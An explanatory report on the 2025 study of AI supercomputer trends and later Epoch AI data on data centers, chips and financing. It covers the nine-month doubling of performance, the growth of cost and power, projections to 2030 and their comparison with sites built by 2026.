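# The nine-month doubling of AI supercomputer performance

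## What the 2025 study counted, and how

Between 2019 and early 2025, the computing performance of the world's leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled about every year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) derived these figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from a dataset of about 500 systems, which they assembled from public sources because no comparable dataset existed.

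Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim released *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025. Pilz worked at Georgetown University, and Sanders and Rahman at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Heim belonged to both Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper also appeared at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

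### Why the existing lists would not do

The Top500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a test called LINPACK. Owners enter voluntarily, and a cloud company has little reason to, because the test takes machine time and engineers away from paying work and the result gives competitors information. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. They have since resumed at least some reporting, and TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, as the new No. 1 in June 2026. But the list still omits most of what AI companies build. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centers take up the new hardware.

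LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI performance because it tests 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 64 binary digits, while AI developers train their models at 16 bits or fewer. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require 64-bit calculation and exclude methods that compute at lower precision and then refine the answer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on LINPACK, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision.

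Better data on AI systems existed behind paywalls. SemiAnalysis and the news outlet The Information keep databases for subscribers, and the research firm Omdia tracks chip shipments. Pilz and colleagues note that such firms usually don't disclose their methods or sources and focus on the current market, so their databases are a poor basis for a historical trend.

### Chips, speed and precision

An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates the training of neural networks. For chips missing from Epoch AI's hardware catalogue, the team looked for low-precision arithmetic, dedicated matrix units, fast memory and a record of use in training a notable model.

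The study measures performance in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. It calculates a system's performance by multiplying the maximum that the manufacturer advertises for one chip by the number of chips. Real training runs are slower, so when the team compared supercomputers with actual runs, they assumed that developers reach 40% of the maximum. Slow connections between chips or immature software can lower that further. SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, even though its advertised speed is higher. FLOP/s can be a very poor measure of performance for inference, the running of a finished model. NVIDIA's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but roughly matches it on some inference work because its memory is fast.

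Precision is the number of bits used to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact but lets chips calculate much faster. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and then partly to 8-bit, so a trend line needs a fixed precision. Pilz and colleagues measured growth at 16 bits, for which they had figures for 92% of the systems they analyzed. Using each machine's fastest mode would have overstated the practical performance of early-2020s systems with 8-bit support, since few developers trained at 8 bits then.

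To make these numbers easier to picture, the team also converted them into H100-equivalents by dividing each system's performance by that of one H100. The result depends on which numerical precision is used. Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 37,632 AMD chips, equals 14,566 H100-equivalents when 16-bit speeds are compared. The published dataset lists it at half that, 7,283, because the team divided each system's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. Frontier's chips don't get the same speedup at 8 bits. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the number as a "sense" of scale that is more useful for systems built since about 2021 than for older ones.

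### What qualified as an AI supercomputer

To be counted, a system had to contain suitable chips, stand on one contiguous campus, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer that existed when the system first ran. The team measured performance for this threshold at the fastest of the three precisions. The threshold rose as the largest supercomputer became more powerful, and in March 2025 it was 2,000 H100-equivalents. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, would have fallen just short if it had opened that month.

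The campus rule was a compromise. Pilz and colleagues considered counting only chips within a single building, but some owners link several buildings so closely that they operate as one machine. A fixed radius of two or five miles would have required exact locations, which they lacked for most systems. They also considered dropping the distance limit and counting any set of chips that could train a large model together. This definition was the most relevant to AI development but the least practical, because owners almost never publish how their sites connect.

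The dataset describes individual sites, so it does not capture combinations of campuses, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly used to train models. A site may therefore have less computing power than a company can use to train one model. The definition also includes systems whose internal networks are too slow for efficient large-scale training. The team defended including them by arguing that an owner can replace the network for roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost.

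### From web pages to 57 machines

The team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, taking the top 10 to 30 results for each. They also searched year by year for individual countries. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracted the name of any cluster on each page, along with the number and type of chips if given. After merging duplicates, the team had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They checked more than 500 key systems again, focusing on machines that were very large for their time, most Chinese systems and outliers.

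Other entries came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, from benchmark results and from the Top500 itself. Top500 entries often list the number of accelerator cores but not chips, so the team divided the core count by the cores per chip. Start dates were harder to establish because owners rarely announce them. The team generally used the date of the first report that a system existed, and expected most dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. A consistent delay would shift the trend line later without changing its slope.

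Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper withholds their method because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have since lost their information or begun to serve malware. For the same reason, the public dataset omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, which can change a value by up to a third. Outsiders therefore cannot check these entries individually, although Epoch AI offers trusted researchers access on request (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025).

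The raw collection had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues cut it down as follows:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 1% threshold or otherwise unsuitable | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single site | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet running in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

The study used the 470 systems to calculate the shares held by owners and countries, dropping an older version of a machine once its upgrade came online. It calculated growth rates from only the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they first ran, between January 2019 and March 2025. These were about one in seven of the 389 systems in the filtered set that started running in that period. The study also included a less thorough search of 2016 to 2018 to establish which machines were in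 the top ten at the start of that period.

### Estimating power and cost

Owners had reported power figures for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, the team calculated peak demand:

*Power = chip's rated power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE*

The factor of 2.03 accounts for the processors, switches and storage around the AI chips, and comes from the specifications of one NVIDIA H100 server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power to the power that reaches its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion. The team put it at 1.10 for AI facilities in 2025.

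The largest machine in the dataset was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and located in Memphis, Tennessee. Its 200,000 chips draw 700 watts each, or 140 MW in total. Multiplying this by 2.03 gives 284 MW for all the computing equipment, and multiplying that by 1.10 gives about 312 MW for the site, which the paper rounds to 300 MW.

Where both reported and calculated figures existed, the correlation between them was 0.97. This supports the relative sizes, but a formula that ran 20% high everywhere would correlate just as well. To check the absolute level, we can use a later estimate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and company disclosures, puts the computing equipment at 278 MW in February 2025. Both estimates start from the same chip count, so their agreement mainly supports the factor for other hardware. Even so, Epoch AI has since lowered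 that factor to 1.82 in the dataset's documentation, which would reduce the figure for the whole site to 280 MW. All these figures are for peak demand, and average consumption is usually only a fraction of it.

Cost is much less certain. Again the team preferred reported figures, but Epoch AI lists one for only 28 of the 482 systems in the public dataset. The usual method was a calculation:

*Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85*

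The factor 1.64 converts the price of the chips into the price of complete servers, 1.23 adds the network between servers, and 0.85 applies an assumed bulk discount of 15%. Multiplied together, they add about 71% to the price of the chips. The result excludes the cost of the building, electricity and maintenance.

Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to lie within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, which they put at $7 billion, the range is from a little over $2 billion to about $22 billion. Their formula gives $967 million for Frontier, compared with a reported cost of $620 million in 2025 dollars. The Colossus estimate seems more accurate. Epoch AI's later figure of $10.5 billion for Colossus includes the building and other construction costs. If Colossus follows the typical split in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025),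 where $30 billion of every $44 billion goes to computing hardware, its hardware accounts for about $7.2 billion.

A proportional error that stayed the same from year to year would not affect the growth rate of cost. The 15% discount is a bigger problem because the buyers changed. National laboratories, which owned many of the leading early systems, often negotiated far larger discounts than companies did. Where the team had to estimate a laboratory's cost, they probably set it too high, which would make later growth look slower than it was.

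### How much the dataset missed

The team estimate that they counted 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They found 20–37% of all the H100s NVIDIA had produced, about 12% of its older A100s, and under 4% of Google's TPUs. The H100 range is wide because outside estimates of H100 production run from 2.5 to 4.5 million. They could account for 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's.

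Much of this unevenness arises because some companies gain more from publicity than others. NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise large installations. Google uses its TPUs in-house and has little reason to describe more than a few of them. The search phrases also favored NVIDIA over Google, since they named three NVIDIA chips and no TPU.

Such gaps most affect claims about particular companies or chip types, and Pilz and colleagues draw no conclusions about either. Finding a single large system can also change shares of the total, since Colossus alone makes up almost a quarter of the American capacity in the dataset. The team still trust their finding that ownership moved from the public sector to companies, because the shift is large and appears throughout the dataset. The dataset also likely understates the shift, because governments publicize their machines more readily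 than companies do, so most of the missing systems are probably private.

Their evidence for the country shares is weaker. They compared their Chinese total with an estimate by the market research firm IDC and found that they had captured between 10% and 20% of Chinese capacity in every year from 2020 to 2024, similar to their overall coverage. But they found no reliable total for any other country, and coverage could differ twofold between countries even within that range. If they had captured 20% of Chinese capacity and only 10% of American, the true ratio of China to the United States would be half the one they recorded. The dataset includes only 3% of the chips owned by the Chinese company ByteDance and none of Tencent's, which suggests the opposite error, that China's share is understated. However, many Chinese entries give a performance figure without a chip type and so are left out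 of that count. Errors of this size would change the exact percentages but would not erase an American lead as large as the one recorded.

The growth rates depend less on overall coverage than on whether the team found the largest machines. Coverage of those was better but still had large gaps. The team matched about half of the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025 to a system that the developer used or could plausibly have used, with official confirmation for a third. They had no match for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

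Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU Clusters". It says many such clusters do work unrelated to AI, and some lack the networks that demanding AI workloads need. It has since marked the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to its newer database of AI data centers.

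## What doubled every nine months, and why

Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.54× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.35× to 2.74×. They took the performance of each of the 57 systems and the date it first ran, and fitted the constant growth rate that best matched the whole set. At that rate performance multiplies by 2.54 every year, so the doubling time is the power to which 2.54 must be raised to give 2:

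*Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 2.54 = 0.693 ÷ 0.932 = 0.74 years*

The fitted line gives a doubling time of 8.9 months, with an interval of 8.3 to 9.7 months. The interval reflects only how widely the 57 systems scatter around the line. It doesn't account for large machines missing from the dataset or for the choice of 2019 as the starting year.

The choice of precision hardly affects this rate. Performance grew 2.55× a year when measured at each system's fastest precision, and 2.60× when measured at 8-bit alone. But the 8-bit trend starts only in July 2021, once 50 systems in the dataset supported 8-bit arithmetic.

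### More chips and faster chips

The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.60× a year. Multiplied together, they give 2.56× a year, which matches the overall rate to within rounding. If owners had added chips at the same pace but chips had not become faster, performance would have doubled only every 18 months.

| Leading systems, 2019 to March 2025 | Growth a year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
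|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74× | 9 months |
| Number of AI chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78× | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11× | 13 months |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36× | 1.29–1.42× | 27 months |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15× | 12 months |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× | 28 months |

The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general grew about 1.38× a year, more slowly than that of the chips in these systems. This is probably because the builders of the largest machines buy the best chips available. NVIDIA's V100 supplied more than 90% of the installed performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

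The same growth can also be broken down by cost or by power. Hardware spending on leading systems grew 1.92× a year, while performance per dollar grew 1.36×. Their power requirements grew 1.95× a year, while performance per watt grew 1.34×. Each pair multiplies to 2.61, slightly more than 2.54, probably because the trends were fitted separately and some systems have no cost or power figure.

The cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, rose about 20% a year, and the power per chip rose about 22%. Performance per chip rose faster, so arithmetic became cheaper and more energy-efficient. For example, in Epoch AI's chip sales data, an A100 costs $12,000 and draws 400 watts, while an H100 costs $25,000 and draws 700 watts but is about 3.2 times as fast. The H100 therefore provides about 1.5 times the performance per dollar and 1.8 times the performance per watt.

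The efficiency trend mostly reflects chip specifications. The team applied the same factor for servers and switches to the many machines whose power they estimated, so those estimates would not reflect a better server design. They assumed that cooling and power conversion improved by less than 2% a year, with PUE falling from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. Their conclusion that better chips account for almost all the gain therefore follows partly from their method. The size of the gain is easier to trust, because it is close to an independent figure. Data from Benhari and colleagues (2024), who studied the energy use of the Top500, imply that its most efficient machines improved by 1.31× a year between 2013 and 2023.

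Performance per dollar may have improved faster since then. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, compared with the study's 36%. Somala's figure covers chip spending in general and excludes the cost of servers and networks. Part of the gain comes from buyers moving to each new generation of chips.

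### Why the record rose more slowly than the trend

The performance of the world's largest AI supercomputer doubled about every 13 months, more slowly than the nine-month trend. Summit, the record-holder in January 2019, reached 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and Colossus reached 1.98 × 10²⁰ in March 2025. That is about 57 times as much, or growth of 1.9× a year. The fitted line behind the nine-month figure rose more than 300-fold over the same period, and the low end of its confidence interval implies a rise of about 190-fold.

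A footnote in the study gives Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which is ten times too high. Summit's 27,648 V100 chips each reach 125 trillion operations per second, which confirms the lower value. The study's list of record-holders uses the right number:

| Date | Largest known system | 16-bit FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
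| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 108,000 | no figure | no figure |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

The line and the record diverge because the regression is fitted to all the systems that entered the top ten, about nine a year, and gives each the same weight. Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened Summit in 2018, before the period of the fit, so Summit isn't one of the 57 points. It was also far bigger than most of the machines that came after it. If Colossus lay on the line, the line would have started at about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in January 2019, and Summit's performance would have been 5.5 times as high. If Colossus was above the line, as one would expect of a record-holder, the gap was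 even larger. Much of the growth since 2019 therefore came from new systems catching up with Summit's size.

Pilz and colleagues found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend. They couldn't tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset is missing bigger ones built in between. They also point out that the early machines mainly served scientific research, so they may not be comparable with systems built to train large models. Including them would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips, but the team judged the data from before 2019 too thin to use.

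The record also rose unevenly. By June 2024 it had gone up only sevenfold, or 1.4× a year, and then it rose eightfold in nine months. According to Epoch AI, this last rise came in two steps, when Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. A growth rate calculated from record-holders therefore depends heavily on whether the period ends before or after Colossus. A fit to 57 systems is much less sensitive to a single machine.

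These are also only the largest systems the team knew about. Epoch AI has since identified a Google site, Papillion, that had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. That is more than three times the size of the Meta system that led the list two months earlier, so the true jump to Colossus was probably smaller than eightfold.

Summit was also ahead of its time in efficiency. Colossus needed about 23 times as much power as Summit and cost 35 times as much, so performance per watt rose about 2.5-fold and performance per dollar only 1.6-fold. The trend lines imply that both should have risen more than sixfold. The price comparison especially favors Summit, because Oak Ridge reportedly got a discount of close to 50% on its chips.

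### The older trend in supercomputing

Benhari and colleagues found that the performance of the first-placed machine on the Top500 grew by a factor of 1.45 each year between 1994 and 2023, doubling every 1.87 years. Pilz and colleagues offer two explanations for the faster growth of AI supercomputers. First, AI workloads consist largely of matrix operations that can run in parallel, so designers could specialize AI chips for them, and these chips improved faster than general-purpose processors. Second, large technology companies rapidly increased their spending on AI systems in the 2020s, while governments, which paid for most of the machines that shaped the Top500, increased their budgets slowly.

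Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The Top500 figure tracks successive first-placed machines at 64-bit speeds, while the 2.54× figure tracks new entrants to the top ten at advertised 16-bit speeds. The Top500 figure is more comparable to the growth of the AI record, which was 1.9× a year up to Colossus and only 1.4× up to June 2024. Judging by the known record-holders, the largest AI machine grew no faster than the old Top500 trend until companies began to build on the scale of Colossus, although growth in the rest of the top ten had picked up earlier.

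### From supercomputers to training compute

Training compute is a total number of operations, so it depends on how long a run lasts as well as on how fast the machine is:

*Training compute = peak performance × share of the peak achieved × length of the run*

If training runs achieve a constant share of peak performance, training compute grows at the rate of performance growth multiplied by the rate at which runs lengthen. To test whether supercomputer performance had grown fast enough to explain the growth in training compute, Pilz and colleagues looked only at company-owned systems, which carried out the vast majority of training runs. They used each system's fastest precision because Epoch AI's database of models does not record the precision used in training. Measured this way, performance grew 3.0× a year. The largest training runs also became 1.4× longer each year, which together would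 imply 4.2× annual growth in training compute. Sevilla and Roldan (2024) found the same rate for the largest models between 2018 and 2024, with an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×. The headline performance growth rate of 2.54× would have given about 3.6×, at the bottom of that range.

The 3.0× annual growth combines a 1.83× increase in the number of chips with a 1.65× increase in performance per chip. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, extra chips account for about 42% of the growth in training compute, faster chips for 35% and longer training runs for 23%.

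The team also estimated the performance that each of the largest training runs required by dividing the run's compute by its duration and by the assumed 40% use of peak performance. Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. The required performance grew somewhat faster than that of the actual systems, at 3.4× a year against 3.0×, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The data are too noisy to exclude a real difference of this size, which would cut the tenfold margin in half in under six years.

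Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate indefinitely. If their length kept growing by 1.4× a year, the largest runs would take 16 months in 2030, longer than the optimum Sevilla calculated in 2022. Once runs stop getting longer, supercomputers will have to grow faster to sustain the same growth in training compute. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by about 5× a year since 2020, with an interval of 4× to 6× that includes the 4.2× figure.

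### Growth in AI chips worldwide

Two later figures from Epoch AI are easy to mistake for updates of the nine-month result, but they cover AI chips sold worldwide, whatever the size of the system they end up in. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October 2026, its researchers Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months.

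Both the seven-month and nine-month figures describe growth in the chips added each quarter, although the headlines suggest that the seven-month figure describes the total stock. For January's seven-month figure, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter since 2022 and got 3.3× a year, with an interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. October's nine-month figure, equal to 2.5× a year, starts in 2024. It leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew at roughly 6× a year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by NVIDIA's new H100. Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may be only a lull between chip generations, as NVIDIA had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

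Epoch AI separately estimated that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about seven and a half months, and that installations that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. The January headline was therefore roughly right about the stock in 2025, even though the regression behind it measured sales. Epoch's two figures imply that the stock grew even faster in 2024, perhaps close to fourfold, although small rounding errors would change that number a lot.

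The worldwide figures cannot confirm or refute the trend for individual supercomputers. They count H100-equivalents at 8 bits, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains, while the study used 16 bits. They also include millions of chips outside the leading systems. Epoch AI put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. If that total tripled in 2025, it was about 5 million at the start of the year, and the 200,000 in Colossus were about 4% of it. The capacity of the largest single data center has followed yet another trend, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

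An older Epoch AI estimate, covering nearly the same years as the study, found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. Leading supercomputers grew only slightly faster, which suggests that their growth came mostly from a general expansion in computing power and little from a growing concentration of chips in a few giant machines.

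### Running models improved faster than raw speed

FLOP/s also understates recent gains in inference. Jason Li of Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models to estimate capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of advertised speed therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as it had a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) nevertheless found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the world's estimated inference capacity.

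## The projection to 2030 and what has been built since

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 by starting from Colossus as it stood in March 2025 and assuming that performance, chip count, hardware cost and power would each keep growing at their rates since 2019. The projected machine would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They call this approach simplistic and expect it to give only rough estimates.

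| Date | 16-bit FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10²¹ | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10²¹ | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10²² | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

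The figures for June 2026 are lower than the team's own method implies. March 2025 to June 2026 is 15 months, but the team applied only one year of growth:

*One year: 200,000 × 2.54 = 508,000 H100-equivalents*

*15 months: 200,000 × 2.54¹·²⁵ = 641,000 H100-equivalents*

With the full 15 months of growth, the June 2026 machine has 360,000 chips, needs 700 MW and costs $16 billion. The later rows are also three months short, so the 2030 machine should have about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP/s and need 10 GW.

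The choice of growth rate affects the projection more. Colossus held the performance record, but the 2.54× annual rate describes systems entering the top ten. The record had risen only 1.9× a year. At that rate, the leading machine in June 2030 would reach 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, less than a third of the published figure. The team also notes that growth rates for company-owned systems alone would give higher values. The performance of those systems grew 2.7× a year, which would lead to about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2030, six times the lower projection.

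### What was running in June 2026

In March 2026 the largest AI data center was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 690,000 H100-equivalents. By late May it was Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which Epoch AI put at about 760,000. Colossus 2, a second Memphis site from Elon Musk's company, overtook both within weeks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 15 June.

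| | Published projection, June 2026 | With 15 months of growth | New Carlisle, March 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 640,000 | 690,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 700 MW | 1.1 GW | 946 MW before cooling |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion | $25 billion |

The columns measure slightly different things. The projection uses 16-bit speeds and the later estimates use 8-bit speeds, but this makes little difference here, because the main AI chips of 2026, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The difference in scope is bigger. The study counted chips on one contiguous campus, while Epoch AI groups buildings up to roughly 10 km apart if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Prometheus occupies more than one site, so the study might have counted its sites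 separately.

The costs also needed converting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion of capital for every gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and the rest for land and construction. New Carlisle had 910 MW of such equipment, which gives $35 billion in capital and $24 billion in hardware. Adding 20% to the 910 MW for cooling and other overhead gives the 1.1 GW in the table. Because the cost is calculated from power at a fixed ratio, the last two rows are not independent tests.

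The projection was too low. Colossus 2 reached its level of performance about seven months before the recomputed path does, in January 2027, and its power was ahead by a similar margin. It had about 440,000 chips, 2.2 times as many as Colossus in March 2025, and each was about 2.5 times as fast. The trend implied that the number of chips and the speed per chip would each grow only 1.8-fold.

Two weeks earlier, the gap would have been smaller. Prometheus was less than 20% above the recomputed figure on the projection's date. That is well within the margin of error for such estimates, since Epoch AI expects four in five of its figures for record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. The figure for Colossus 2 is more certain because the chip counts come from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing.

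### The seven-month trend

These estimates come from a dataset that Epoch AI launched in November 2025, which relies far less on owners' announcements than the study's dataset did. Large AI data centers give off so much heat that most have cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use this to calculate how much power the computing equipment can use. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, they infer the type from the company's recent acquisitions, then estimate the number by dividing the available power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server's power.

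Epoch AI checks its power estimates against permits and company statements. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first misidentified the type of cooler and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

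In June 2026 Epoch AI used the dataset to track how the capacity of the largest operating data center had grown since August 2024. It fitted a line to ten record-setting observations, from a handful of sites that sometimes broke their own records. The line rises 3.3× a year, which doubles capacity every seven months. To test how much data errors could matter, Epoch AI repeated the fit 1,000 times with random changes to the capacities and dates. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, or doubling times of about ten to five months.

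This doesn't show that the nine-month trend has sped up. The simulated range includes 2.54×, and the seven-month figure covers only the leading supercomputer. The series also begins in August 2024, as the first part of Colossus came online, so it includes a boom but not the slow years before it. The record has clearly grown faster since then than over the study period as a whole, but less than two years of irregular jumps isn't enough to establish a new long-run rate.

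Power grew more slowly than computing performance. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record power for computing equipment at one site had risen 2.3× a year since mid-2024, with a 90% interval of 1.9× to 2.7×. The study's rate of 1.95× is inside that interval. Dividing the 3.3× annual growth in computing by 2.3 suggests that record-holders' computing per watt grew about 1.4× a year, close to the study's 1.34×.

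### A shorter lull than expected

Epoch AI expected that after Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Three sites would then bring growth back towards the trend. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas was due to reach 2.0 million in October 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, was due to reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

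Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents about two weeks early and kept growing. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. Extending the seven-month line to that date gives about 1.46 million, so the record was still on trend. A third building should take the site to 1.8 million in early 2027, also close to the line. If these plans hold, the lull will last from about the spring of 2027 until late in the year.

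It could last longer if the next sites are late, as several have been. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five data centers would pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. New Carlisle did so in March, two months late, and Colossus 2 by June, four months late. By November 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had also passed 1 GW, but Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still appeared to be below that level. Cedar Rapids was supposed to have almost a million H100-equivalents by the middle of that month. At the end of the month, it was still not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000.

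### Chips and money

Pilz and colleagues asked whether the world could supply two million chips for one machine in 2030. They used estimates that NVIDIA was shipping 2 to 4.5 million AI chips a year, and took a growth rate of 1.3× to 2× a year from earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. This gives annual production of 7.4 to 144 million chips in 2030, so two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the total. The 27% figure, which would be an extraordinary share for a single project, assumes both the lowest starting point and the slowest growth.

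So far, the world's chip supply has grown roughly in step with the largest site. Epoch AI estimated that chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Colossus 2 in June 2026 amounted to about 5% of that total, similar to the original Colossus's share in early 2025.

The projected $200 billion covers only hardware. The team add about $90 billion for the building and its power and cooling systems, for a total of $290 billion. The newer cost model, at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, gives $285 billion if 9 GW of total power supports 7.5 GW of equipment. In early 2025 the team considered such a sum plausible because Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, Amazon's cloud division planned to spend more than $100 billion, and OpenAI had announced up to $500 billion over four years for Stargate.

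Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $413 billion in 2025, 84% more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Companies can't pay for much more out of current income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of these four and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

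Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute, using the AI company Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt: $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for five data centers. The chip designer Broadcom promised to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. Lenders therefore took some risk on Anthropic directly, but most of the money depended on Broadcom's stronger credit.

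The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. It drew on a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, smaller cloud companies without the cash flow of Google or Amazon. Both accounts can be right, because a shortage of capital for smaller builders may not stop the largest project. Anthropic is also a favorable case, because its annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026. This kind of lending would be much riskier if revenue slumped.

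### Power

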